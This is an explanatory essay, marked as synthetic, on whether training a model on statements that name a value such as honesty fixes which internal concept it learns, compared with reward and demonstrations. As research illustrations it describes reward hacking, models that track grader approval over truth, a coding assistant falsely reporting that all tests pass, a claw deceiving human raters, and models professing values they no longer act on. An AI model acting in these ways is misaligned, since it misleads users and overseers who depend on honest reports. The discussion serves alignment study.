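# Does training on statements that name a value settle which concept a model learns?

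## What it means to train a model by reward, by example or by statement

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Companies build assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini by training these networks in stages, and in the later stages they try to give the assistant certain values, such as honesty. Developers can reward the model when it behaves honestly, give it examples of honest behaviour to imitate, or train it on statements that the assistant values honesty. Training on statements is the newest of these methods. Rewards and examples leave open whether the model learns the concept of honesty or one that only looks like honesty from the outside, and some researchers hope that training on statements can settle this.

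### What pretraining leaves behind

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict the next word throughout a very large body of books, news, code and forum threads. After each prediction, they adjust its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Nobody labels any of the text as good or bad, true or false.

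*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a network learns so much from the simple task of predicting text. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a network needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it needs some model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Training a network to predict human writing rewards the great many concepts that help it anticipate what people will write.

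Truth is a well-studied case, and it bears directly on honesty. Much text is false, so it is not obvious why a text predictor should represent which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that falsehoods cluster. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat, and a network that represents the first claim as false will predict the second one better. In a corpus of annotated news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.0009 against 0.00044). This is a loose proxy for clustering of false statements, since a news story can accurately report that something did not happen.

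Their toy model makes the incentive exact. Each training sequence holds two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading saves, when it predicts the second attribute, an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

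bits, in the limit of very many possible attributes. The saving is a full bit when ρ is one half and shrinks to nothing as ρ approaches 0 or 1. Small networks that the researchers trained on such data memorised the individual facts first and only later came to separate true sequences from false ones.

For such a network, whether a statement is true is an *internal variable*, meaning something the network represents and computes with, and on which its behaviour can depend. Researchers usually look for internal variables with a probe, a simple classifier used to read the variable from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes beliefs that a probe could still decode in a model's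 upper layers, although altering them there did not steer the model's recommendations. There may also be more than one variable for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models hold a range of them, some covering nearly every kind of statement and others only a narrow domain.

Pretraining also teaches a network many rivals to the concepts of truth and honesty. An encyclopaedia's formal tone, for example, helps predict whether a passage is accurate, and Ravfogel and colleagues find that a more abstract truth variable, which does not depend on vocabulary, emerges more slowly. A network trained on most of the internet has presumably also learned what reviewers like to hear, how honest people behave in novels, and how people talk when they want to seem sincere. All of this helps it predict text, and it is still in the network when a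 developer starts training it to be an honest assistant.

### Examples and rewards

After pretraining, a network is called a base model and will continue any text in any voice. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations in which the assistant replies the way they want, and train the network to predict those replies. This uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and changes only the text.

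In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. A person, another model or a program scores each reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score is a single number that doesn't record why a reply was good, so an honest reply can earn the same score as one that only seems honest to the grader.

Training by example and training by reward both count as *behavioural training*, because the model learns from what the assistant did or from which of its actions scored well. The boundary with training by statement is not completely sharp, since a demonstration in which the assistant explains at length why it will not deceive someone contains statements about values as well as an example of acting on them.

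### Training on statements

*Declarative training* uses text that states or explains what a model values, without showing the model acting on those values. Meinke and Evans (2023) drew an early version of this contrast in *Tell, don't show*, where declarative statements in the training data conflicted with "procedural" examples. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, is a clear case of declarative training. Reward hacking means earning a high score while violating the intent of the task. The training documents discuss at length whether Claude does this, but contain no examples of it.

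Since few people have written at length about the values of a particular assistant, developers have another model write the training text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the usual method. A language model generates *synthetic documents* that reinforce some proposition, and the developers train the target model on them as though they were more pretraining data. That project used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 20 million tokens for a single proposition. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) lists news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary as types of synthetic document, all written on the assumption that the proposition is true.

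The phrasing also varies, and this may matter more for values than for facts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried documents saying that Anthropic wants Claude to be a certain way, that Claude tends to be that way, or that Claude prefers to act that way. The first phrasing describes what the company wants, while the other two describe the assistant.

This training usually comes between pretraining and post-training, in a phase called *midtraining*. The term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between those two in which developers mix specialised text, commonly code or mathematics, with general text. The phase is typically smaller than pretraining and larger than fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*,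 apply the idea to values. They mix documents that have no user and assistant turns with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Other researchers call much the same procedure synthetic document fine-tuning, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) treats the two as mechanically equivalent.

Anthropic trains models on documents, then on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, according to Kutasov and colleagues. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same first two steps for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents teach the model what its principles are and why it has them, and the demonstrations teach it to act on them.

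Real document sets seldom contain only statements. Baines and colleagues note that their corpus contained many explicit demonstrations before they filtered some out, and Anthropic's includes fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, which are demonstrations in document form. When a model improves after training on such a mixture, the improvement may or may not be due to the statements.

### How a statement can change behaviour

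In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on descriptions of a behaviour would then produce it. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including statements that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. To answer correctly, in German, the model had to combine two facts from training and act on the result.

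*Out-of-context reasoning* means using facts learned in training to reach a conclusion or choose an action when those facts are not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, adds that the reasoning must be non-trivial and that its steps must not appear in the prompt or the reply. The steps happen inside the network, or in some cases over the course of training. Training by statement depends entirely on this ability. Without it, a model trained on articles about the assistant's honesty would learn only to write more such articles.

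The ability was fragile in 2023. Berglund and colleagues failed with a single wording of each description, and succeeded only after adding paraphrases, 300 per chatbot in one experiment. Even then, the version that identified the chatbot by its company's name worked only in part. Later document sets already have that variety because they contain thousands of articles and scripts on one theme.

Marks and colleagues offer an account of why training by statement works. In their view, a language model resembles an author, and the Assistant is a character whose lines it writes. Post-training and documents that describe the character both provide evidence about what the character is like, and the network can use either when it generates the next line.

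### Having a concept, believing it applies, acting on it

Talk of a model "learning honesty" runs together three things that can come apart.

A network can have a concept without applying it to anyone in particular. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes. These become active when an emotion is relevant to the passage, but do not by themselves track any one character's feelings over time, including the Assistant's. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out, a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a character in a story. The same should hold for honesty, since a good novelist needs the concept of honesty to write a liar.

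Learning a concept is also different from believing that it describes oneself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical Brad Pitt who wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model may have learned that Claude values honesty without connecting this to the reply it is about to write. Kutasov and colleagues found slight evidence of this gap when their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

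"Belief" is shorthand here, but researchers can test whether a model believes a statement or can only recite it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) check whether a model uses an implanted fact in distantly related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact as they do ordinary knowledge.

A model can state a value without acting on it. Baines and colleagues, for example, trained models that kept professing a motive they no longer acted on. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach in treating a value as a standard that guides action, and formalise it as a function from situations to choices. Under this definition, two values differ if they lead to different choices in at least one situation, whatever the model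 says about itself.

### An honest assistant, read four ways

Developers might want an assistant to be honest, meaning roughly that it asserts only what it represents as true and does not try to create false impressions. They could train it on thousands of documents containing sentences like "the assistant values honesty". The word "honesty" could then attach to at least four things inside the network.

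On the *value reading*, the assistant cares about honesty itself. Suppose it is preparing a chart for investors. Every figure is correct, but the vertical axis starts at 95, so a flat year looks like a boom. The reviewers check only the figures and would pass the chart as honest. The chart contains no false sentence, so it does not resemble a typical lie, and nobody has mentioned honesty. Of the four readings, only the value reading gives the assistant a reason to redraw the axis.

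On the *approval reading*, the word refers to whatever graders or developers would endorse under that name. Ying and colleagues built test questions in which a user claims, for example, a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and announces a preferred answer, to see whether the model abandons its own. If that user were also the grader, and sincerely mistaken, he would mark agreement as honest and accurate, so an assistant that tracks his endorsement would agree with him. A developer who knew the right answer would endorse something else, so the assistant's answer depends heavily on whose approval it tracks. The value and stereotype readings both favour the assistant's own answer, the latter because honest characters are known for standing up to authority.

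On the *stereotype reading*, a word such as "honest" attaches to the typical features of the people and cases it is used to describe. Honest critics in fiction, for example, tend to be blunt. Suppose a user submits an excellent short story and asks for an honest opinion. Honesty requires praise here, and a competent grader would endorse it, but a model that had learned the stereotype would tend to find fault.

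Finally, on the *wording reading*, the model learns little more than the vocabulary of honesty. For example, a coding assistant has failed to fix a bug and must report its status to reviewers, who can check the report by running the tests. An honest assistant admits the failure. So does one that seeks approval, because the reviewers would catch a false report, and one that plays a stock honest character, because that character owns up to mistakes. An assistant that fits the wording reading may put honest-sounding words in a false report, such as "in the interest of full transparency, all tests pass."

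A real network could learn some blend of these. In most everyday conversations, the four assistants would say much the same things, and a grader who saw only those conversations would have no reason to score them differently. When training data fit several internal concepts equally well, they do not determine which one comes to drive behaviour. This may be called *concept underspecification*. The proposed remedy is to name the concept, and the question is whether training on a sentence such as "the assistant values honesty" favours the value reading where reward could not.

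## Why reward and demonstrations leave the concept open

A developer who has rewarded an assistant for honest replies, or shown it thousands of them, has some evidence about which concept now drives its behaviour. How much evidence depends on the rival concepts. A training case favours one reading of "honesty" over another only if the two readings predict different replies to it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Write V for the value reading, A for the approval reading, and d₁ to dₙ for the replies that the developer rewarded or demonstrated. If the cases are independent given the reading, then

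P(V | data) / P(A | data) = [P(V) / P(A)] × [P(d₁ | V) / P(d₁ | A)] × … × [P(dₙ | V) / P(dₙ | A)].

The first bracket on the right is the odds before training. Each later bracket equals 1 if both readings make that reply equally likely, so any number of such cases leaves the odds unchanged.

### Twenty untypical cases

An example with invented numbers shows how much such data can do. It leaves out the wording reading, which graders can often catch by checking whether a report is true. Before training, the value reading has probability 0.2, and the approval and stereotype readings have 0.4 each. The developer then adds 20 untypical cases like the excellent short story from the previous section, where only the stereotype of the blunt critic gives a reason to withhold praise. In this example, a model that has learned that stereotype praises such a story only half the time.

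| Reading | Probability at the start | Probability of giving each observed reply | Probability after 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.333 |
| Approval | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.667 |
| Stereotype | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |

Each case multiplies the odds against the stereotype reading by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so twenty cases multiply them by about 376,000 and leave that reading with almost no probability. The value reading rises from 0.2 to a third, but only because it gains a share of the probability that the stereotype reading lost. The odds of value to approval remain 1 to 2, so even another 20,000 cases of the same kind could not lift the value reading above a third.

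The developer would see the assistant improve, since it now praises good stories and criticises bad ones, but both remaining interpretations would produce that behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study of how far trained models follow their graders, starts from the same problem. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's intent and a model that seeks reward produce identical outputs.

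Demonstrations also leave the concept open. If annotators write replies they consider honest, "what is honest" and "what annotators consider honest" predict those replies equally well, except where the annotators are wrong.

### What gradient descent changes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time. Unlike Bayes' rule, it does not assign a probability to each possible reading, but the results can be similar. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent arrived at each of the functions that fit a training set perfectly, and compared this with the Bayesian probability of the same functions. The two correlated well, and the paper concluded that stochastic gradient descent behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". The study used networks that were small by present standards and trained them on labelled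 examples, which resembles learning from demonstrations more than learning from reward.

Reinforcement learning departs further from Bayes. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that is a mixture of fixed policies (a policy is a rule for choosing replies). Training changes only each policy's share of the mixture. They prove that every policy earning less than the top reward eventually vanishes, and that among policies tied for the top, whichever starts ahead keeps extending its lead. For shares w_A and w_V of an approval policy and a value policy that both earn the top reward r*, the ratio obeys

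d/dt log(w_A / w_V) = (w_A − w_V)(r* − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture at that moment. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning, trace this to sampling. The more common behaviour comes up more often, so training reinforces it more often.

With the example's starting shares (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4), these equations give a worse result for honesty than Bayes' rule did. By the time the stereotype policy has shrunk to 1% of the mixture, the approval policy holds about 88% and the value policy about 11%. The odds of the value policy against the approval policy have fallen from 1:2 to roughly 1:8, although the two earned the same reward throughout. If the value policy had started ahead, the same mechanism would have worked in its favour.

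A real network is not a mixture of three fixed policies, and Geodesic's researchers say plainly that their toy models prove nothing about language models. In their simulations with small batches of sampled replies, luck in the first few steps could also decide which behaviour won. The Bayesian arithmetic still shows that when two concepts lead to the same replies, the reward gives no information about which one the developer meant. If the odds of the two concepts change anyway, the cause is the starting point, the training algorithm or chance.

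### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration of the problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and gets 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. The reward was correct all along, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same number of points on every training level.

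It can be hard to guess which stand-in a network will learn. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and the second part rated positions next to the end wall most highly. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials that got that far, so the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their own maze agents followed shape more than colour. The reward in these mazes favoured neither feature. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive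 biases, meaning the leanings that a network and its training algorithm have before they see any data.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to automate the search for useful levels, using an adversary that generates situations where the agent gets far less reward than it could have. In these situations, pursuing the goal tends to require different behaviour from pursuing its stand-in.

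Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, added information that the reward did not provide. Their program used unrewarded play on the new levels to generate two hypotheses about what the points had been for. A person then picked one of two pictures, which supplied a single bit of information. The resulting agent reached the coin in 71.7% of levels, against 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a policy that only moved right.

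Reward quickly resolves concept underspecification when developers can build cases that separate two concepts and can score those cases correctly. The CoinRun researchers could do both, because the game rewards reaching the coin wherever it is.

### Why approval is the hard rival

A reply's honesty and the grader's approval of it diverge only when the grader misjudges the reply. In those cases, the reward is wrong and favours approval over honesty.

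The mistaken mathematician from the previous section grades the assistant himself and rewards agreement. If the approval reading gives the rewarded reply a probability of 0.95 and the value reading gives it 0.05, adding this one case to the twenty above multiplies the odds of approval to value by 19, from 2:1 to 38:1. The probability of the value reading drops from a third to under 3%.

Except by mistake, a grader doesn't reward replies he disapproves of. His rewards therefore fit the reading "what this grader approves of" at least as well as they fit the value reading.

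*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into theorems. It defines an honest answer as one that reports what the agent itself considers most probable, and compares an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. In one example, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if a human engineer has labelled every training snippet correctly, the agent may have learned either to predict whether code is correct or to predict the engineer's label. The two predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

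Their results concern agents that are "robustly capable", which means that they act optimally, as measured by the evaluator's rewards, under every shift in conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This strong conclusion depends on the strong premise of optimality. The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the simulator instead of the honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it assumes indifference, whereas training that starts from a pretrained network might well favor some of these agents over others.

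Ordinary mistakes by human raters can reward the wrong behavior. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) describe a simulated claw that human raters were training to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as though it was grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. Ngo and colleagues argue that if supervisors regularly score replies on the basis of false beliefs, a model could learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, because pursuing that goal would get more reward than telling the truth.

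Developers can plant errors that an ordinary reviewer would miss, such as a bug in a program or a falsified column in a spreadsheet, and reward the assistant for reporting them. This is strong evidence against the concept "what an ordinary reviewer would approve of", but no evidence against "what the people who planted the error would approve of". The method still helps considerably, because a better-informed grader's approval differs from honesty in fewer situations. A model that tracked the approval of a very well-informed grader would be honest nearly everywhere that anyone could check. The concepts would still differ on questions to which nobody involved in training knows the answer, where users depend most on the assistant's honesty.

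More generally, approval keeps recurring as a candidate concept because somebody chose every example in the training set. A learner taught right and wrong by example has to work out which concept the examples are meant to illustrate. "The sort of reply that these people select" fits all of them, including the teachers' errors. A more capable learner is more likely to discover this concept, so capability alone doesn't solve the problem.

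### What behaviour reveals about preferences

A formal result about people is relevant to the same difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and is trying to work out what the person wants. They model the person as a reward function R, which ranks outcomes, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The observer knows π and must find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

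"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner outputs π no matter what reward function it receives. For example, a man who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and be good at losing, and his moves alone don't show which.

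Preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem either, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Some of the shortest accounts are absurd. In one, the person has no preferences and just happens to act this way. In another, he wants precisely whatever he does and is perfectly rational. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the preferences and the planner. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. To get any further, they say, the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and observation cannot supply these.

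The theorem does not rule out using reward to produce an honest model. The competing accounts of the chess player predict the same moves in every game, but an honest assistant and an approval-seeking one draw different charts for the investors. Enough accurately scored cases could distinguish the two assistants, as randomly placed coins distinguished the CoinRun agent's possible goals. A developer who cares only about conduct can also ignore an assistant with reversed values and a reversed planner, since it would behave flawlessly.

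The theorem does carry over wherever someone has to interpret an error. If the assistant leaves the misleading axis as it is, the developers must decide whether it did not care or did not notice. The theorem also applies to the graders, because their scores are behaviour. Suppose they usually reward accuracy but now and then reward a flattering falsehood. This record fits graders who want honesty and sometimes slip (the value reading) and equally well graders who want to hear their own beliefs repeated and never slip (the approval reading). However many scores the same graders give, choosing between these readings requires an assumption about which scores were mistakes.

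### The odds before reward training begins

The main reply is that the example's starting odds were arbitrary, and the result depended on their putting honesty at a disadvantage. Pretraining exposes a language model to the concept of honesty in many settings, but not to the particular people who will grade it. If the value reading starts at 0.8 and its two rivals at 0.1 each, the same twenty cases raise it to 0.89, and honesty now extends its lead in the idealised mixture of policies. On this view, reward also acts as a selector, strengthening one of the concepts the network already has, and the most available one may be the right one.

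Ngo and colleagues are pessimistic overall, but they expect models that generalise widely to form goals from robust, high-level representations. They mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. It had evidently learned something closer to "follow instructions" than to a list of English phrases.

Experiments also show that earlier training affects what a model values after later training. Brown and Young compared 108 maze agents, most of them trained on one goal object and then on another. The agents trained on both still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. However, the order of the stages explained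 only a modest part of the variation, since a predictive model that ignored it did nearly as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that tendencies language models acquired in pretraining still influenced their behaviour after fine-tuning and preference training.

One of Geodesic's toy models comes closest to the case of honesty. It contains an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought that perform equally well on the training task and differ only outside it. Training runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked identical throughout, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in new situations. A favourable start settled the outcome in this model, and the developers could not have discovered this from any measurement on the training task.

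However, a head start protects a concept only while its rival gets no more reward. In another of Geodesic's models, an AI can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully, or it can use a hack that always collects the reward. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the AI first learns to do the work properly, but with further training it switches to the hack. Graders who sometimes misjudge honest replies create the same sort of gap between honesty and approval. In the Bayesian version, even with starting odds of 8 to 1 for value over approval, two cases like that of the mistaken mathematician lower the probability of the value reading to about 2%. A learner that allowed for mistaken graders would shift less, but the equations for reinforcement learning include no such allowance.

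Training on more varied tasks may also work against the head start. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, treats reasoning about the grader as one skill and doing the tasks directly as many separate skills. In this toy model, a sufficiently varied set of tasks makes reasoning about the grader dominate, however rare it is at first, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. These assumptions are disputable, and the toy model's author asks readers not to take its details seriously. But an experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points in a similar direction. On tests far from the midtraining data, further reinforcement learning outweighed whatever alignment the trained model had started with.

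Pretraining therefore reduces the difference between reward and statements but doesn't eliminate it. A network trained with reward may arrive at honesty by default. Reward and statements both depend on concepts from pretraining, so statements have no source of meaning that reward lacks. Documents about an assistant's values are another way to shift the same starting odds.

The remaining difference is which cases a developer can show the model. A score can reflect only what the grader is able to judge. A document can describe an assistant that redraws the investors' chart even though every reviewer would have passed the original, and developers can write this without first catching a real model in that situation. A demonstration can also cover such a case if its author invents the scenario and so knows the truth about it. In this respect, carefully written demonstrations are closer to statements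 than to reward. But developers also chose to write the document, so a network could fit it by learning either that the assistant cares about honesty or that developers approve of assistants who redraw charts.

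## The argument that a name selects the concept

Reward and demonstrations can convey honesty only through examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. A word can convey a concept without examples if the learner already has that concept. Someone who knows what a mammal is can understand the sentence "bats are mammals" without seeing a dog, a horse and a whale. Pretraining exposes a language model to the word "honesty" in an enormous number of contexts, so perhaps a developer can convey the concept just by using the word.

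### Four premises

In full, the argument has four premises.

1. *Distinctness.* The pretrained network has an internal variable for honesty, separate from its variables for what graders approve of, how honest people typically behave and how they talk.
2. *Naming.* In training text, the word "honesty" activates the variable for honesty and not one of those rivals.
3. *Attribution.* Training on sentences such as "the assistant values honesty" links that variable to the network's representation of the assistant.
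4. *Control.* The link governs what the assistant does, including in situations that the documents never describe.

If all four hold, training on the word produces the value reading, and nobody has to find and score the cases where honesty and approval diverge. But a model that satisfied only three could still go wrong. If only control failed, for example, the model would describe the assistant's honesty accurately and then report that a broken program passes its tests.

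| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| A word's past uses may not settle what it refers to in a new case | Naming |
| "Honesty" may refer to whatever graders or developers endorse | Naming, and distinctness if the network has one variable for both |
| "Honesty" may refer to the typical honest character | Naming |
| The model may learn about a character called Claude and not apply it to its own replies | Attribution |
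| The model may learn to talk about honesty and little else | Control |
| Later training may break the link | Control |

Attribution already has some support from Berglund and colleagues' German-speaking chatbot.

### Choosing a goal from what a network has learned

An earlier version of the argument concerned the goals of AI systems in general. In 2024 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, described a family of methods that he called "goals selected from learned knowledge". These methods let a network first learn about the world, in any way that works, and then make one of the representations it has formed its goal. Herd thought most alignment research instead tries to construct a goal inside the network by rewarding the right behaviour. He suspected that prediction forms richer representations than reward does, because a prediction error carries information about everything that happened,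 whereas a reward is a single number.

Herd compared the problem to explaining kindness to an alien who shares no language with us. We could show it people helping each other and animals, and perhaps some science fiction in which humans and aliens get along. The alien might understand, or it might learn something close but wrong, such as charity in a disparaging sense. We would do better if we could read its mind and signal "that!" whenever it thought of kindness. A shared language would be better still, because we could then say the word "kindness" and also explain at length which thing we meant.

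One method Herd had in mind is to write the goal in plain words into the instructions of an agent built around a language model. He grouped it with two older proposals that depend on something like reading the alien's mind.

In 2023, Steven Byrnes proposed a plan for a hypothetical "brain-like" AI in which one part produces thoughts and another part, the critic, rates how good each thought is. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire tells them the moon is awesome, and that they take this to heart. They might gaze at it more, collect moon-themed trading cards and oppose anyone who planned to blow it up, because the moon now affects the rating of every thought that contains it. Byrnes suggests that developers could do something similar to an AI by finding the neurons that are active when it thinks about human flourishing and giving that pattern a very high rating.

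Byrnes himself pointed out that if developers find those neurons by playing the AI a video in which somebody says "human flourishing", the neurons might represent human flourishing or a person saying those words. He hoped to determine which by studying when the neurons fire and what they connect to. The same difficulty applies to naming generally.

He also explained why he had not picked "I am being helpful" as the target. To find that representation, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they cannot tell sincere helpfulness from strategic helpfulness by watching its behavior. "I am being honest" has the same problem. The general concept of honesty is easy to evoke because people talk about it all the time, but someone still has to connect that concept to the AI.

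At the end of 2025, *My AGI safety research* (2025) still listed this kind of intervention as one of two "sketchy plans", although Byrnes had grown more pessimistic about it. He argues that when people ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. The AI would have only a set of associations, which could conflict in a situation unlike any it had learned from. One reader replied that current models already extend human moral judgement to new situations rather well.

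Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his proposal "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for ways to reach a goal, and rewire that process to target the concept. Wentworth assumes that the AI's concepts correspond to human ones and that it has a general search process with a replaceable target.

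Commenters mostly doubted the search process. A chess engine, for example, also relies on shortcuts for judging which moves tend to win, and these would be little use if somebody retargeted it to collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth pointed out that people take on arbitrary tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, so human minds at least seem to have a search process that accepts new targets. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that although an AI may well have concepts that correspond to what people care about, these could be very fuzzy. Wentworth made a related guess that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". He also thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

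### Setting a goal and describing one

Byrnes and Wentworth would both set a goal directly, Byrnes by editing the critic's rating of a concept and Wentworth by editing the input to a search. If the AI is built as they suppose and they have found the right concept, control follows from the design. Training on text doesn't guarantee control, because it changes only what the network predicts. After enough documents about an honest assistant, the network will predict "honesty" more strongly after "the assistant values". This affects the assistant's conduct only if the network uses the same information when it writes the assistant's replies. A developer who relies on documents must therefore also assume attribution and control, and training the network to predict text has to produce both.

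One of Herd's readers raised a similar worry, using the example of a boy who knows that hitting his friends is bad because his mother told him so, but who cares only because he is attached to her. Herd answered that parents can only suggest goals to a child, whereas his method would set the goal's value inside the network. By that standard, training on documents is much closer to suggesting a goal than to setting its value.

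Suggestion might be enough for a language model, though. Johnny has drives of his own that compete with the lesson. On Marks and colleagues' account, the Assistant is a character whose lines the network writes. If the network has no preferences of its own about how the character behaves, a description of what the character cares about may supply all of the character's motivation. This is a hopeful reading of their account, and it works less well once reward training has given the assistant habits that compete with the description.

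Herd thought that language models lack the explicit store of goals his method would edit, and he preferred to add goals to an agent built around the model. He excluded constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the scoring of a model's replies, from his argument because those principles reach the model only through reward.

He also listed ways the selection could fail. Developers might choose the wrong concept, or one that works well in familiar situations but badly in very different ones. Interpretability tools will almost certainly be imperfect. A representation's practical meaning can also change if any part of the network keeps learning, much as words change meaning for people who learn new things. He concluded that developers would probably want to keep the ability to correct the system. He favoured a modest goal, roughly that the AI should do what its user means and check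 first.

The most difficult objection for Herd was that reward may also select goals from learned knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings as the reward, and on one view it mostly picks out a kind of behaviour that the pretrained network could already produce. Herd agreed, and added that even if this view is false, such training still selects among learned concepts, though the ones it selects are poorly specified, such as doing things people like in these contexts. He wondered whether he should have called his own approach "explicit goal selection".

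This concession makes the argument depend heavily on naming. Reward acts on the assistant's own replies, so it provides attribution, and control over the situations it covers, with almost no extra assumptions. Both reward and statements need distinctness. Statements have two advantages over reward: they can reach cases that no grader could score, and they contain the value's name. If "honesty" evokes the same mixture of honesty and approval that the scores already fitted, the developer has taken on two extra premises and gained very little.

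### Whether models keep a concept apart from its rivals

Distinctness is the easiest of the four premises to examine inside a network, and the clearest evidence concerns harm. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may represent the request as harmful, or only as the sort of request it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two separately.

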